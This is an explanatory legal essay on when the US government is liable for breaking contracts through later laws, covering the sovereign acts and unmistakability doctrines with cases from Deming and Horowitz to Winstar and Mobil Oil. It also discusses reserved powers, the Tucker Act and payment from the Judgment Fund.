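# Sovereign acts and unmistakability: when US government promises bind the government

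## What happens when the US government breaks a contract?

The United States government signs contracts much as a company does. It buys food for the army, leases out the seabed for drilling, and sold life insurance to soldiers during the First World War. Unlike a company, it can also pass a law that prevents it from keeping a promise it has already made. American judges have developed two doctrines for deciding who then bears the loss. The sovereign acts doctrine protects the government when a law aimed at the general public incidentally interferes with a contract. The unmistakability doctrine keeps judges from concluding that the government surrendered its governing power when the contract is silent or vague on that point.

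In 1981 the oil companies Mobil and Marathon bought ten-year renewable rights to look for oil and gas off the coast of North Carolina. Each paid about $78.26 million up front, according to the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such cases, and owed yearly rent on top. The companies still needed a series of government permissions before they could drill, and much of what they had paid for was the chance to seek those permissions under agreed procedures. In 1990 Congress passed the Outer Banks Protection Act, which blocked the approvals. The companies sued, and in *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled that the government had broken its promise and must pay them back.

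Lawyers treat the US government as having two roles, though to the companies it was a single party that took their money and then stood in their way. In 1865 the Court of Claims, then the court for suits against the government, wrote of the "two characters which the government possesses as a contractor and as a sovereign". The Supreme Court adopted that language in *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), its founding case on sovereign acts. Much of the law on broken government promises concerns when courts should treat the two roles separately.

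### Changing the law and owing money

Congress was free to pass the 1990 Act to protect the coast, and the Supreme Court did not strike it down, but the government still owed $156 million. A court can decide whether a new law is valid without deciding who pays for a contract that the law makes impossible to keep.

The usual remedy for breach of contract is money. In *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. United States* (2026), a dispute over pandemic grants to restaurants, the Federal Circuit repeated the standard distinction that damages compensate for a loss, while a specific remedy gives the claimant the very thing owed. Specific performance, a court order to do what was promised, would have required the government to process Mobil's drilling plans as if Congress had never passed the 1990 Act. A refund left the Act in place.

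Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1897 that the duty to keep a contract means "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it", and nothing else. Justice Antonin Scalia relied on that line in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the leading modern case on government promises and later laws. Justice David Souter, who wrote the plurality opinion (the one with the most votes behind the judgment when no opinion has a majority), replied that courts order specific performance, which requires a party to do what it promised, in a fair number of cases. He preferred Holmes's example of someone who makes a binding promise that it will rain tomorrow. That person cannot make it rain, so the promise amounts to taking the risk of dry weather and paying if it comes. An agency that promises a certain legal treatment is in a similar position, because it does not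 control Congress. Judges can therefore read its words as a risk-shifting promise, meaning a promise to pay for the loss if the law changes, rather than a promise not to change the law.

If contractors can bill the government for every change in the law, Congress may hold back from laws the country needs. In his opinion, Souter concedes that agreements to pay for such changes may indirectly deter regulation by raising its cost. He answers that all regulation costs something, and that a government that could break its promises without paying would find it harder to strike bargains and would pay more for the ones it got. Taxpayers would therefore bear part of the loss anyway, through higher prices. That seems right for a government that buys and borrows constantly, though the argument is about incentives and nobody in the case estimated the size of the effect.

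### Permission to sue

Under sovereign immunity, someone owed damages for a broken contract can sue the United States only where it has consented by statute. In the early republic, people with unpaid claims had to petition Congress for a private bill. Congress grew tired of these bills and in 1855 set up the Court of Claims, which at first could only recommend what Congress should pay. In 1863, after the recommendations had also become too many to handle, Congress gave the court the power to issue final judgments. *The Court of Federal Claims and the Trump Administration's Contract and Grant Terminations* (Hontos, Weisenburger and colleagues, 2025), a law-firm primer, traces this history.

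The main statute today is the Tucker Act of 1887, which now gives the Court of Federal Claims power to decide claims founded on "any express or implied contract with the United States", along with certain claims under the Constitution, statutes and regulations. The court succeeded the Court of Claims after reorganizations in 1982 and 1992. *Government Contracts and the Federal Circuit* (Swan, 2015) cites a description of the government's contract liability as the widest waiver of immunity in the country's history.

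The waiver is limited. The Tucker Act creates no rights of its own, as the Federal Circuit noted in the restaurant case, so a claimant has to point to a contract or some other source of law that entitles them to money. The court can also award little besides money. Congress lets it add a few orders to a judgment, such as reinstating someone in a government job or correcting a record, but it has no general power to issue injunctions. A contractor who wants the government to carry out its promise will usually have to look elsewhere, and in 2025 and 2026 courts still disagreed about where, mostly in suits over cancelled grants.

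Congress can also withdraw the government's consent to be sued. The Supreme Court explained how in *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the case about soldiers' insurance. The soldiers had paid monthly premiums, while the government paid the running costs and the cost of the extra deaths and disabilities caused by war. In March 1933, as the Depression shrank federal revenue, Congress passed the Economy Act, a statute on veterans' benefits. A thirteen-word clause in it repealed all laws on this kind of insurance. Beneficiaries of two men who had died in 1924 and 1929 sued for payment, and lower courts dismissed the cases on the ground that the government no longer consented to the suits.

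Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for the Court, distinguished the insurance policies from veterans' pensions, which were gifts that Congress could cut at any time. The policies were contracts and therefore property under the Fifth Amendment, so Congress could not cancel them to save money. Brandeis left an exception for action under the "federal police power or some other paramount power", but the government had not claimed to be using any such power.

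This rule strongly protects the contractor, but Brandeis also said that consent to be sued is a privilege, which Congress may withdraw at any time, even if someone paid for it. Congress could close off every remedy, in court and in the agencies, without necessarily repudiating the contract, so long as it still recognized the debt. The beneficiaries' suits survived because Congress had tried to abolish the debt itself and had never separately considered the right to sue. The holder of a federal contract therefore has a constitutionally protected right, but Congress can revoke the remedy. In practice, the Tucker Act's general consent to contract suits has lasted since 1887.

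### From breach to payment

Most cases in the Court of Federal Claims arise under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, which covers most ordinary government purchasing. A contractor with a claim under the Act must first take it to the contracting officer, the agency official responsible for the contract. If the officer denies the claim, the contractor generally has one year to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. For contracts outside the Act, the general limit is six years from when the claim arose.

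The Court of Federal Claims hears only suits against the United States. It has sixteen active judges, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent for fifteen-year terms. The Tucker Act gives it exclusive jurisdiction over claims above $10,000, according to an archived Justice Department manual, *Court Of Federal Claims Litigation*. Once someone files suit, Justice Department lawyers take over from the agency's own and can settle the case even if the agency objects. Hontos and colleagues think this can help a claimant, since the new lawyers often take a fresh look at the dispute.

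The losing side can appeal to the Federal Circuit and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The oil companies won in the Court of Federal Claims, lost in the Federal Circuit in 1999 and won in the Supreme Court in 2000. The Federal Circuit then affirmed the original money judgments, a decade after the law that blocked the companies' approvals.

The Constitution allows the government to pay a judgment only with money Congress has appropriated. Before 1956, Congress generally had to appropriate money for each judgment separately, and interest accrued while claimants waited. That year it created the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation with no fixed ceiling, and in 1961 it extended the fund to settlements, according to *Understanding the Judgment Fund* (2026) by the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A contractor can therefore be paid without Congress voting on the judgment,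 and Congress would have to act to stop a payment it opposed.

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which runs the Fund, lists the conditions for payment in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The award must be final and for money, the statute behind the Fund must authorize the payment, and no other source of funds may be legally available. If an agency has an appropriation it could lawfully use to pay the award, the Fund cannot pay, even if that appropriation is too small.

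An authorized official of the agency must submit the request, because claimants cannot apply themselves. The Bureau checks that the judgment is final and that the Fund is the right source, but it does not review the merits. It subtracts certain debts the claimant owes the government. A complete request usually takes about two weeks. An award of $100 million or more must be submitted as several smaller claims, because the payment field in the Bureau's system holds only ten characters.

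The agency that made the contract bears the cost of claims under the Contract Disputes Act because it must later reimburse the Judgment Fund, but agencies don't have to do this for most other judgments.

Congress created the Fund by ordinary legislation and could change it. CREW, an ethics watchdog critical of how the executive branch uses the Fund, lists options in *It's time for Congress to check the Judgment Fund's pockets*, including capping payments and returning to a separate appropriation for every judgment. CREW calls the second option unlikely and inefficient, given that the Treasury processed more than 9,000 payments from the Fund in fiscal year 2025.

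### One Congress and the next

Congress cannot guarantee that the law will never change, because one Congress cannot stop the next from legislating. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1765 that acts of Parliament that try to limit later parliaments do not bind them, since each parliament has the same absolute authority as the one before. The Supreme Court has repeated the rule for American legislatures many times. Vermeule and Posner (2002), who question the rule in *Legislative Entrenchment*, describe the Court as treating it as a constitutional axiom.

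The rule fits America less well than England. Historically, no higher law bound Parliament, whereas a written constitution can hold an American legislature to earlier commitments. *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) arose after Georgia's legislature tried to take back land that an earlier legislature had granted. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that a legislature can repeal its predecessors' general laws, but wrote that it cannot reverse transactions already completed under those laws. The land had already changed hands, and the Constitution forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts.

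The Contract Clause's prohibition applies only to the states. The Supreme Court has relied on cases such as *Lynch* to conclude that Congress can bind later Congresses to some extent by creating vested rights. The *Winstar* plurality called the extent of this power "somewhat obscure". The Court has tended to avoid the question by reading contracts narrowly, which is much of the reason for the unmistakability doctrine.

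Paying damages mostly resolves the conflict between holding the government to its contracts and leaving later Congresses free to change the law. The Congress of 1990 had the same power over the North Carolina coast as the Congress of 1981, and it used that power, but the government still owed money to the companies that had bought the leases.

When a new law breaks a promise the government made earlier, the government has four defences that a private company would not. Its lawyers raised all four in *Winstar*, a suit by savings institutions that had lost an accounting benefit regulators had promised them, and the Court rejected them all on the facts.

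- Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government as contractor is not liable when its own public and general acts, meaning laws or orders aimed at the public at large and not at its own contracts, obstruct a contract.
- Under the unmistakability doctrine, a court will not read a contract as surrendering sovereign power unless the surrender appears in unmistakable terms.
- Under the reserved powers doctrine, a government cannot contract away certain essential powers at all, which is why Mississippi could outlaw lotteries a year after chartering a company to run one.
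- Under the express delegation doctrine, an official can surrender sovereign power by contract only if a statute expressly allows it.

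## When do the government's own general acts excuse its breach?

The Supreme Court adopted the sovereign acts doctrine in *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a dispute over surplus silk. Horowitz bid in December 1919 for silk that the Army's Ordnance Department was selling. By his account, an official agreed that he could resell the silk before he finished paying for it, and promised that the government would ship it from Washington within a day or two of getting his instructions.

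Horowitz found a buyer, a New York silk company, on January 30, 1920. On February 16 he paid the balance and asked the board to send the silk to the company at once, by freight. Two days later the board told him it had ordered the shipment, but the silk stayed in Washington because the United States Railroad Administration, the agency through which the government had run the railroads since the war, had embargoed freight shipments of silk. By the time Horowitz learned this on March 4, the price in New York had dropped sharply. The government sent the silk by express, and it arrived around March 12. The buyer refused it, and Horowitz had to sell it for $10,811.84 less than the agreed price. He sued for that sum under the Tucker Act.

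The government filed a demurrer, an objection that a claim fails in law even if every fact in it is true. The Court of Claims dismissed the suit without a trial in 1923, in a single paragraph. It noted that Horowitz had not called the embargo unlawful, that he had chosen how to ship the goods, and that the government had tried in good faith to follow his directions.

The Supreme Court affirmed on a broader ground. It assumed that Horowitz had a valid contract for prompt shipment, but held that the United States as a contractor is not liable for an obstruction "resulting from its public and general acts as a sovereign". Most of the reasoning in the three-page opinion is a quotation from a Court of Claims case decided sixty years earlier.

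### Rations, surveyors and mules

The rule began with the Court of Claims' October 1865 decision in *Deming v. United States*. Deming had contracted to supply daily rations to the Marine Corps during 1861, and that August Congress raised the duty on some of the goods he needed. He took a second contract for 1862. That February Congress passed the Legal Tender Act, which created a paper currency, and his costs rose again. He delivered the rations in both years and claimed $3,558.48, arguing that Congress had in effect changed the terms of his contracts.

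Judge Nott, who wrote the opinions in all three of the early cases described here, answered that a general statute affects a government contract just as it affects similar contracts between citizens. The United States as a contractor, he wrote, is "not responsible for the United States as a lawgiver". Deming could not win his suit against the government because he could not have won it against a private buyer.

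The Court of Claims' *Jones v. United States*, also from 1865, extended the rule from statutes to executive acts. Two civil engineers had surveyed Indian lands for the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, and the government had paid them the full price. They sued for another $24,026.09 because the Army had hindered their work by withdrawing troops from posts in the area, contrary to the Indian treaties. Nott rejected the claim. He wrote that the government's two characters "cannot be thus fused", and that a court cannot make it pay damages as a contractor for what it did as a sovereign.

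Nott said "fused" because the engineers' argument depended on treating the government as one person. In ordinary contract law, as Justice Scalia explained in his *Winstar* opinion, someone who hires you implicitly promises not to stop you from doing the job. A private client who hired surveyors and then sent their guards away could well owe them money. In this case the government was both the client and the commander of the troops. By separating the two roles, Nott treated the withdrawal as an outside event that happened to both parties to the contract.

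The separation was hard on the contractor in the Court of Claims' *Wilson v. United States* (1875). In 1864 he brought a large number of mules from Kentucky to deliver to the Army in Washington, just as Confederate forces under General Jubal Early threatened to take the city. Guards turned the mules back at the picket line because the military governor had forbidden anyone to approach the defences. The contractor's agents told the guards that the mules were for the Army and that enemy cavalry was approaching. They asked to send one man to get permission to enter from the Quartermaster-General, who had bought the animals. The guards refused, and the Confederates captured the mules. The Quartermaster-General still made the contractor deliver the full number.

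Nott accepted that the contractor would have performed in full if soldiers had not stopped him. He still dismissed the claim, because the governor was not a contracting officer and his order would also have stopped mules bound for a private buyer. A narrower ground also supported much of the result. When an enemy captures goods in transit, their owner bears the loss, so the contractor could at most have claimed the direct expenses of the delay.

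### What counts as public and general

A court applying the sovereign acts doctrine asks whether the government's act was public and general, and whether that act caused the failure to perform.

Suppose the Army sells 1,000 surplus generators to a dealer and promises to deliver them by June 1. In May, Congress bans the sale or delivery of any generator that emits more than a set amount of smoke until its owner has refitted it. The Army refits the generators and delivers them in October. By then the dealer has lost a customer, and it sues for $300,000. The ban is public and general because it covers factories, shops and private owners as well as the Army. If the Army would otherwise have delivered on time, the ban caused the delay and the Army owes nothing. The Army would have to pay if it had forgotten to book trucks and would have missed June 1 anyway, because the ban would not have caused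 the delay.

Now suppose that the price of generators doubles after the sale and Congress passes a law forbidding the Army to deliver the ones it sold to this dealer, while everyone else can go on trading generators. The law causes the Army's failure to deliver, but it targets one of the government's own contracts, so the doctrine gives the Army no defence. The dealer may never get the generators but can recover money. The Court of Claims rejected the defence in a real dispute of this kind in 1978, in a suit by Sun Oil. As the *Winstar* plurality noted, the Interior Secretary's actions there were "directed principally and primarily at plaintiffs' contractual right".

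The Supreme Court gave causation little scrutiny in *Horowitz*. The silk eventually went by express, which suggests the government could have sent it that way in February. The plaintiff complained in the petition that the government had failed to ship by either method, but also blamed the embargo, and the Court took the petition as conceding that the embargo had caused the delay.

Generality is harder to judge, since most laws fall somewhere between my two examples, one covering everyone and the other covering one dealer. Burch, a lawyer at a federal bank regulator, suggests in *Purchasing the Right to Govern* (1999) comparing the number of people a law affects with the number whose government contracts it disrupts, then looking at how directly and seriously it affects those contracts. By that measure, Burch thinks, *Horowitz* set a low bar for generality. It is unclear from the opinion whether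 the embargo covered anything besides silk. If Army surplus made up much of the silk on the market, many of the shippers that the embargo stopped may have been the salvage board's own customers.

Schwartz (2004), in *Centrality of U.S. Military Procurement*, describes the embargo in *Horowitz* as covering "non-essential shipments", but the Supreme Court's opinion mentions only silk. An embargo on all non-essential shipments would be much more general. In *Winstar*, the justices disagreed, among other things, about how heavily a law can fall on the government's own contracts and still count as general.

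A contractor can also bargain for a promise that the government will cover losses caused by its general acts. The Court of Claims held in 1968, in a case that the *Winstar* plurality cited, that a court can find such a promise even where the contract does not state it expressly. If the Army had promised to cover the dealer's losses from any new emissions law, it would have to pay even though the ban was general.

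### Parity or immunity?

Lawyers disagree about how much protection a public and general act gives the government. On the parity reading, the doctrine puts the government in the position of a private party whose performance a law prevents. On the immunity reading, such an act can never make the government liable for breach, even where a private party in the same position would have to pay. This immunity differs from sovereign immunity because it is a defence the government raises in a suit already before the court. The doctrine does not affect whether a court can hear the claim, as Morgan (1992) points out in *The Sovereign Acts Doctrine in the Law of Government Contracts*.

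The parity reading relies on the ordinary contract defence of impossibility, which excuses people when an event they neither caused nor expected stops them from performing. A private seller stopped by the silk embargo could have used it. The Ordnance Department faced an extra difficulty because the embargo came from the same government, and people generally cannot rely on an obstacle they created. On this reading, the doctrine solves only that problem, by treating the embargo as somebody else's act, and the government must still prove the rest of the defence. Justice Souter took this view in *Winstar*. The Congressional Research Service's *When Congressional Legislation Interferes with Existing Contracts* similarly describes the aim as making sure that the United States is no worse off than a private contractor when its sovereign acts interfere with its contracts.

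The choice between the parity and immunity readings matters when a private party in the government's position would be liable. Suppose the emissions bill was already before Congress when the Army sold the generators, and both sides expected it to pass. A private seller who promised delivery on June 1 anyway might well be liable, because courts often infer that a party accepts a risk it foresaw but did not address in the contract. The Army would probably be liable too under the parity reading, but the immunity reading would excuse it because the ban covers everyone.

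Both sides can quote *Jones*. In support of treating the government like a private party, Nott wrote that the United States is liable "only within the same limits that any other defendant would be". He also told judges that when the government's public and private acts seem to mix, they should imagine a citizen or company in its place and ask whether the claimant could sue that defendant. For example, if a new duty on goods would let a seller charge a private buyer more, it would let the seller charge the government more, "but not otherwise".

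In support of immunity, Nott ended the same passage with a principle "applicable to all cases", that the United States as contractor is not liable "directly or indirectly for the public acts of the United States as a sovereign". This principle does not depend on what would happen to a private defendant. Chief Justice Rehnquist's dissent in *Winstar* takes the same view, arguing that a general regulatory law cannot create contractual liability for the government.

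The passage that the Supreme Court quoted in *Horowitz* includes the sentence about the "same limits" but omits the instruction to imagine a private defendant, which comes immediately after it, and the closing principle about public acts. So the quoted passage does not settle the matter.

I find the parity reading more convincing as an account of *Jones*, because Nott introduced his closing principle with "we repeat" just after setting out the comparison with a private defendant. The early results don't help much in choosing between the readings. A private buyer would not have owed Deming for higher duties, or the engineers for the loss of their military protection, so both readings give the same result.

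*Horowitz* fits parity less well. A private seller who could have shipped by express would have had trouble proving that prompt shipment was impossible, unless the buyer's request for freight fixed the method of shipment. The Supreme Court did not discuss this, and neither *Horowitz* nor the three earlier opinions mention the impossibility defence. That omission is one of Burch's main objections to Souter's version. He accepts the comparison with private parties, but thinks the courts first separated the government's two roles, which no private party can do, and then used the comparison only to deny contractors an advantage.

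### Criticism of the doctrine's origins

Courts have given little reasoning for the doctrine, even though it can leave a contractor with the whole loss. Schwartz, a government contracts scholar, calls the explanation in *Deming* "laconic to a fault" and says it left many important questions open. *Jones* built on *Deming*, and *Horowitz* quoted *Jones* with hardly any comment. By Scalia's count in *Winstar*, the Supreme Court cited *Horowitz* only once in the next seventy years, in passing.

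*Horowitz* also went further than the cases it relied on. In *Deming* and *Jones* the government had made the contractor's work harder or more expensive but had kept its own express promises. In *Horowitz* it failed to do something it had promised. Schwartz notes this step, which the Court did not explain. The step matters a great deal to anyone relying on a government promise, because it extended the doctrine from the contractor's costs to the government's own performance.

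Schwartz thinks the military setting made judges readier to protect the government. These cases involved Marine rations, troop movements and war surplus, and a court in 1865 would hardly have wanted to review where the Army stationed its soldiers. The doctrine then spread to civilian contracts, where that concern is weaker. Nibley and Totman, two practising lawyers, argue in *Let the Government Contract* (2012) that judges' instinct to overprotect the sovereign when it acts as a contractor is "understandable but misguided".

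Another complaint is that the results are hard to predict. Morgan quoted a 1980 textbook by Ralph Nash and John Cibinic, two leading writers on government contracts, which said that some disputes seemed to have precedents supporting either side. Morgan considered whether "sovereign act" was just a label judges attached to a result, but concluded that the decisions did follow a rule.

Defenders answer that some such rule is unavoidable. Without one, Schwartz argues, the government would have to pay contractors whenever it passed a general law that affected them, or stop buying on the open market. Richard Speidel, whose 1963 article Burch summarizes, gave three reasons for the doctrine: different agencies act separately, liability for every act of government would put an intolerable burden on the Treasury, and contractors should not gain an advantage because their customer is the government.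 An economic study, *Governmental Liability for Breach of Contract*, finds plausible efficiency reasons for many of the special rules on government contracts.

The point about contractors' advantage seems the strongest to me because it explains why Deming should lose without suggesting that the government may break a promise whenever keeping it is expensive. On its own, the argument from cost would also let the government cancel the soldiers' insurance to save money, which *Lynch* did not allow. Schwartz's dilemma is real, but the parity reading avoids most of it, because private customers don't ordinarily compensate their suppliers for new taxes either.

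Speidel limited his argument about separate agencies. He thought the contracting agency had a duty to cooperate with the contractor and should lose the defence if it knew another agency was about to obstruct the contract and said nothing. That could have mattered to Horowitz. The salvage board told him on February 18 that it had ordered his silk shipped, and the court did not say whether the board already knew about the embargo.

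## When does a government contract limit later laws?

The government had definitely promised Horowitz prompt shipment of his silk, and the dispute was about whether the embargo excused it from keeping that promise. The unmistakability doctrine applies at an earlier stage, when a court decides whether the government promised anything about its future laws. Judges developed the doctrine in nineteenth-century suits against states. The Contract Clause prevented a state from impairing its own contracts, and by 1830 courts treated a company's charter as a contract with the state. If a judge found an implied promise in a charter, later legislators could not simply repeal that promise.

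### Banks and bridges

Rhode Island chartered the Providence Bank in 1791. In 1822 its legislature imposed a tax of 50 cents on every $1,000 of a bank's paid-up capital, which it later raised to $1.25. The bank refused to pay, the sheriff and the state treasurer seized the amount from the banking house, and the bank sued them. Its charter contained no exemption from tax, so its lawyers argued for an implied one. They said the state had promised, by chartering the bank, to let it trade for its shareholders' profit. A tax could rise until it took all the profit and closed the bank, they argued, so the state must have given up the power to tax it at all. One lawyer added that the shares had sold for 15 to 25 percent above their original price, partly because buyers thought the legislature had no power over the charter.

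In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Providence Bank v. Billings* (1830), Chief Justice Marshall rejected the argument that a bank's charter implied a tax exemption because a tax could take all the bank's profit. A land tax could do the same, yet nobody thought that land granted by a state was tax-free. Marshall explained that incorporation lets a changing group of people act as one person, and that any exemption from ordinary burdens has to appear in the charter. The whole community has an interest in the power to tax, so courts should not presume that a state has abandoned it where "the deliberate purpose of the state to abandon it does not appear". He left it to elected legislatures and their voters to prevent excessive taxes.

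Marshall left open the possibility of a binding tax exemption. In *New Jersey v. Wilson* (1812), the Court had held New Jersey to an exemption that its colonial legislature had granted for a small Indian tribe's land. Marshall distinguished that case because the legislature had granted the exemption expressly.

Rhode Island's tax had threatened the bank's profits only in theory, but the Massachusetts legislature destroyed the value of a charter. In 1785 it had authorized a company to build a toll bridge from Charlestown to Boston, and in 1792 it extended the company's right to collect tolls to seventy years. In 1828 it authorized the Warren Bridge, which reached Boston about 800 feet from the old bridge and became free after a few years. Travellers stopped paying to cross the old one. The older company argued that the state could not grant it the right to collect tolls and then allow a free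 bridge next door.

Chief Justice Taney answered in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837) that the state had never promised to keep competitors away. The charter contained nothing about other bridges or a protected line of travel. Taney applied Marshall's rule to every power "affecting the public interest", including the power to improve transport, and thought it made no difference that the loss had already happened. He also worried that if courts recognized implied monopolies, old turnpike companies could sue to stop the railroads that had replaced them, and judges would have to invent a width for each company's exclusive strip.

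The decision was hard on the investors, but they had some warning. The 1792 law that extended their charter also authorized another bridge between one and two miles away, and in it the legislators acknowledged that the new bridge might reduce the old one's income.

A company could get the protection if its charter was worded clearly enough. A New York charter made it unlawful for anyone to build another bridge within two miles, and in *The Binghamton Bridge* (1865) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the legislature could not license a competitor inside that limit. The charter itself set the boundary that Taney thought judges would have to invent. The Court still accepted that judges should read an ambiguous public grant in the way that does the state less harm. In 1862 it had written that a state surrenders a power only in "terms too plain to be mistaken", which is close to the modern test.

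### How the rule reached federal contracts

In these early cases, the private party asked the court to strike down the later law. The U.S. Supreme Court plurality in *Winstar* noted that reading the contracts strictly kept states from limiting their own power to change the law too often. In the 1980s, the Court extended this strict reading to federal promises through a suit against an Indian tribe.

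Starting in 1953, the Jicarilla Apache Tribe in New Mexico leased land to oil and gas companies in return for a cash payment, rent and royalties. A typical lease lasted for as long as the wells were worth pumping. In 1976 the tribe, with the Interior Department's approval, began to tax what the companies extracted, at 29 cents a barrel of oil and 5 cents per million British thermal units of gas. Twenty-one lessees sued, arguing that the leases gave them the right to enter and drill on the agreed terms, and that the tribe could not add a tax it had not mentioned when it let them in.

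In *Merrion v. Jicarilla Apache Tribe* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for the tribe. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the companies had confused the tribe's role as a commercial partner with its role as a sovereign. The royalties were the tribe's share of a business venture, while the tax helped pay for government services such as policing. States commonly collect both royalties and taxes from companies that lease mineral land, and these companies were already paying New Mexico taxes on the same production.

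To rule for the companies, the Court would have had to infer from the leases' silence that the tribe had surrendered its power to tax. Marshall refused to require governments to reserve their powers in every commercial agreement. He wrote that sovereign power "will remain intact unless surrendered in unmistakable terms". He also noted that under the dissenters' approach the tribe could never have taxed the companies, however much it cost to provide them with services, because the leases would last until the oil and gas were gone.

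The Court applied Marshall's sentence to the federal government in *Bowen v. Public Agencies Opposed to Social Security Entrapment* (1986). In 1935 Congress doubted it could force the states to take part in Social Security, the national pension and insurance programme, so it left their employees out. From 1950 a state could enrol them by signing an agreement with the federal government, and could withdraw on two years' notice. California signed in 1951, and its agreement repeated the statute's exit clause. By the early 1980s many public employers were leaving, at a cost that Congress estimated at $500 million to $1 billion a year. In 1983 Congress abolished the right to withdraw, even for employers that had already given notice. California had notices pending for 71 local bodies with about 34,000 employees.

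The local bodies started from a stronger position than the oil companies because their written agreement included the right to leave. They claimed that this right was property, which Congress had taken without compensation. The trial judge agreed, and thought the only sensible compensation would be to reimburse their Social Security contributions. Since Congress had plainly not wanted that, the judge declared the law unconstitutional instead.

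The Supreme Court reversed on a narrow ground and a broad one, in an opinion by Justice Lewis Powell that the Social Security Administration reprinted in *SSR 87-10c* (1987). The narrow ground was that California had notice that its exit clause could change with the statute, because Congress had kept the right to alter, amend or repeal any part of the Social Security Act and the agreement was expressly "in conformity with" the Act's section on state employees. The broad ground was that a contract with the government remains subject to later legislation unless the government has given up its power in unmistakable terms. The exit clause gave California a right to leave but did not promise that Congress would preserve that right.

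Powell also rejected the comparison with government debts and with the soldiers' insurance in *Lynch*. The soldiers had paid premiums for their policies, but California had given nothing separate in return for its exit clause and had no power to bargain over it.

In both cases the Court could have reached the same result without the sentence about unmistakable terms. In *Merrion*, the Court had already found that the tribe's power to tax came from its general authority to govern, and it used the sentence only to answer a fallback argument. In *Bowen*, the reserved right to amend was enough to decide the case.

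The Supreme Court applied the unmistakability doctrine in *United States v. Cherokee Nation of Oklahoma* (1987). The tribe owned land in the bed of the Arkansas River under a treaty, and sought compensation when federal navigation works damaged its interests. The government has a long-standing right to improve navigable rivers without paying the owners of the bed. The treaty did not mention that right, so the Court held that the government had kept it. Although the tribe asked only for money, it still had to pass the unmistakability test, because it was owed nothing unless the government had given up control of navigation.

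### Three ways to write the clause

A drafter should deal with changes in the law separately from the benefit the contract grants. For example, suppose a timber company leases federal forest for twenty years. Five years later, Congress limits logging in all forests, public and private, leaving the company able to cut only 4,000 trees a year on the leased land.

The simplest lease does not mention changes in the law. It might read, "The company may cut up to 10,000 trees a year for twenty years." If a later law sets a lower limit, the company has to obey it. The lease expressly gives the company the right to cut, just as California's agreement expressly gave the state the right to leave Social Security, but neither clause contains a promise that Congress will leave the law alone. The company might still recover money if the circumstances showed that the government had accepted the risk of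 a new law, though the justices split on this point in 1996. Adding "in accordance with applicable law" to the lease could weaken even that claim, since the government would argue that the phrase includes later laws.

A promise that later laws will not apply needs much more specific language, such as "For twenty years, no later Act of Congress that limits logging will apply to the company on this land." Like the two-mile clause for the New York bridge, this wording identifies the power and gives it up. A promise that "the government will not interfere with the company's logging" would probably fail, because a court could read it as a promise that forest officials will keep out of the way. The words must "admit of no other reasonable interpretation", the Court said in a 1908 tax case that *Merrion* quotes. Even the specific version may not bind the government if the official who signed it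 had no statutory authority to surrender the power, or if no government can surrender it.

The company's lawyers could instead ask for a promise of payment: "If a later Act of Congress reduces the number of trees the company may cut, the United States will pay the company $40 for each tree lost." Congress could still limit cutting, and the company would have to obey, but if it lost 6,000 trees a year, it could claim $240,000 a year. The Court of Claims approved this kind of promise in *Amino Bros. Co. v. United States* (1967), holding that the government cannot bind itself not to use a sovereign power but can agree to cover the other party's extra costs if it does. The Supreme Court's later wording is less strict about the government binding itself, because it leaves room for the government to surrender a power in unmistakable terms.

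Sometimes a payment has the same effect as an exemption. If Congress taxed each tree instead of limiting the number, and the lease obliged the government to refund the tax, the company would be as well off as if it were exempt. The U.S. Supreme Court plurality in *Winstar* gave a tax rebate as an example of a money claim that has to satisfy the unmistakability doctrine, and thought the repayment in *Bowen* would have had the same effect. A company that wants a refund of a future tax therefore needs contract language as plain as it would need for an exemption.

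Most government contracts do not raise this problem, because an ordinary purchase of supplies does not limit any sovereign power. Burch would apply the doctrine to agreements about the use of sovereign power, but not to agreements the government makes as a private party would, such as when it hires employees.

### Promises a government cannot make

A better-drafted charter would not have saved the Mississippi lottery company. In 1867 the state gave the company a 25-year charter in return for $5,000, a tax of $1,000 a year and a percentage of its ticket sales. The next year Mississippi adopted a constitution that banned lotteries, including those the state had already authorized. In 1874 the attorney general sued to shut the company down, and the state courts ruled that it could no longer do business there. The company relied on the Contract Clause. It did not need to argue that the charter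 implied a right to run a lottery, because that was the charter's whole purpose.

The company lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880). Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that no legislature can "bargain away the public health or the public morals". Protecting them is part of the police power, a government's general power to regulate for health, safety, order and morals. In 1848 the Court had taken a similar view of eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use. In 1914 it described the police power as "inalienable even by express grant".

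If states could escape any contract by pointing to the police power, lenders would have little reason to trust them. In 1962 New York and New Jersey passed laws to reassure investors in the Port Authority, which the two states run together. The laws barred using money pledged to the Authority's bondholders to subsidize railroads. In them, the states "covenant and agree with each other and with the holders of any affected bonds" (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *U.S. Trust Co. of New York v. New Jersey*). In 1974, as transport problems grew, both states repealed the promise, and a bank acting for the bondholders sued.

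The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the bondholders by four votes to three in *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977). Justice Harry Blackmun accepted that a state cannot contract away its police power or its power of eminent domain. According to a law review note on the case, *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey*, he regarded any such contract as void from the start. But he classed the 1962 promise as purely financial, and states can bind themselves to such promises. A state can still break a financial promise if it has a good enough reason, but the Court looks at that reason more sceptically when the state is escaping its own obligation.

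The New Jersey courts had upheld the repeal as a reasonable use of the police power, so Blackmun's classification strongly affected the outcome. The classification is also debatable, because a limit on spending for trains is a limit on transport policy. The distinction is easier to apply to the timber lease. A state that promised never to restrict logging would probably be giving up its police power, so the promise would be void, but the state could validly promise to pay $40 a tree.

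The unmistakability doctrine concerns what the government promised. Rhode Island, for example, could have exempted the Providence Bank from tax but had not done so. The reserved powers doctrine concerns what a government is able to promise. Under that doctrine, Mississippi licensed the lottery but could not guarantee that it would stay legal.

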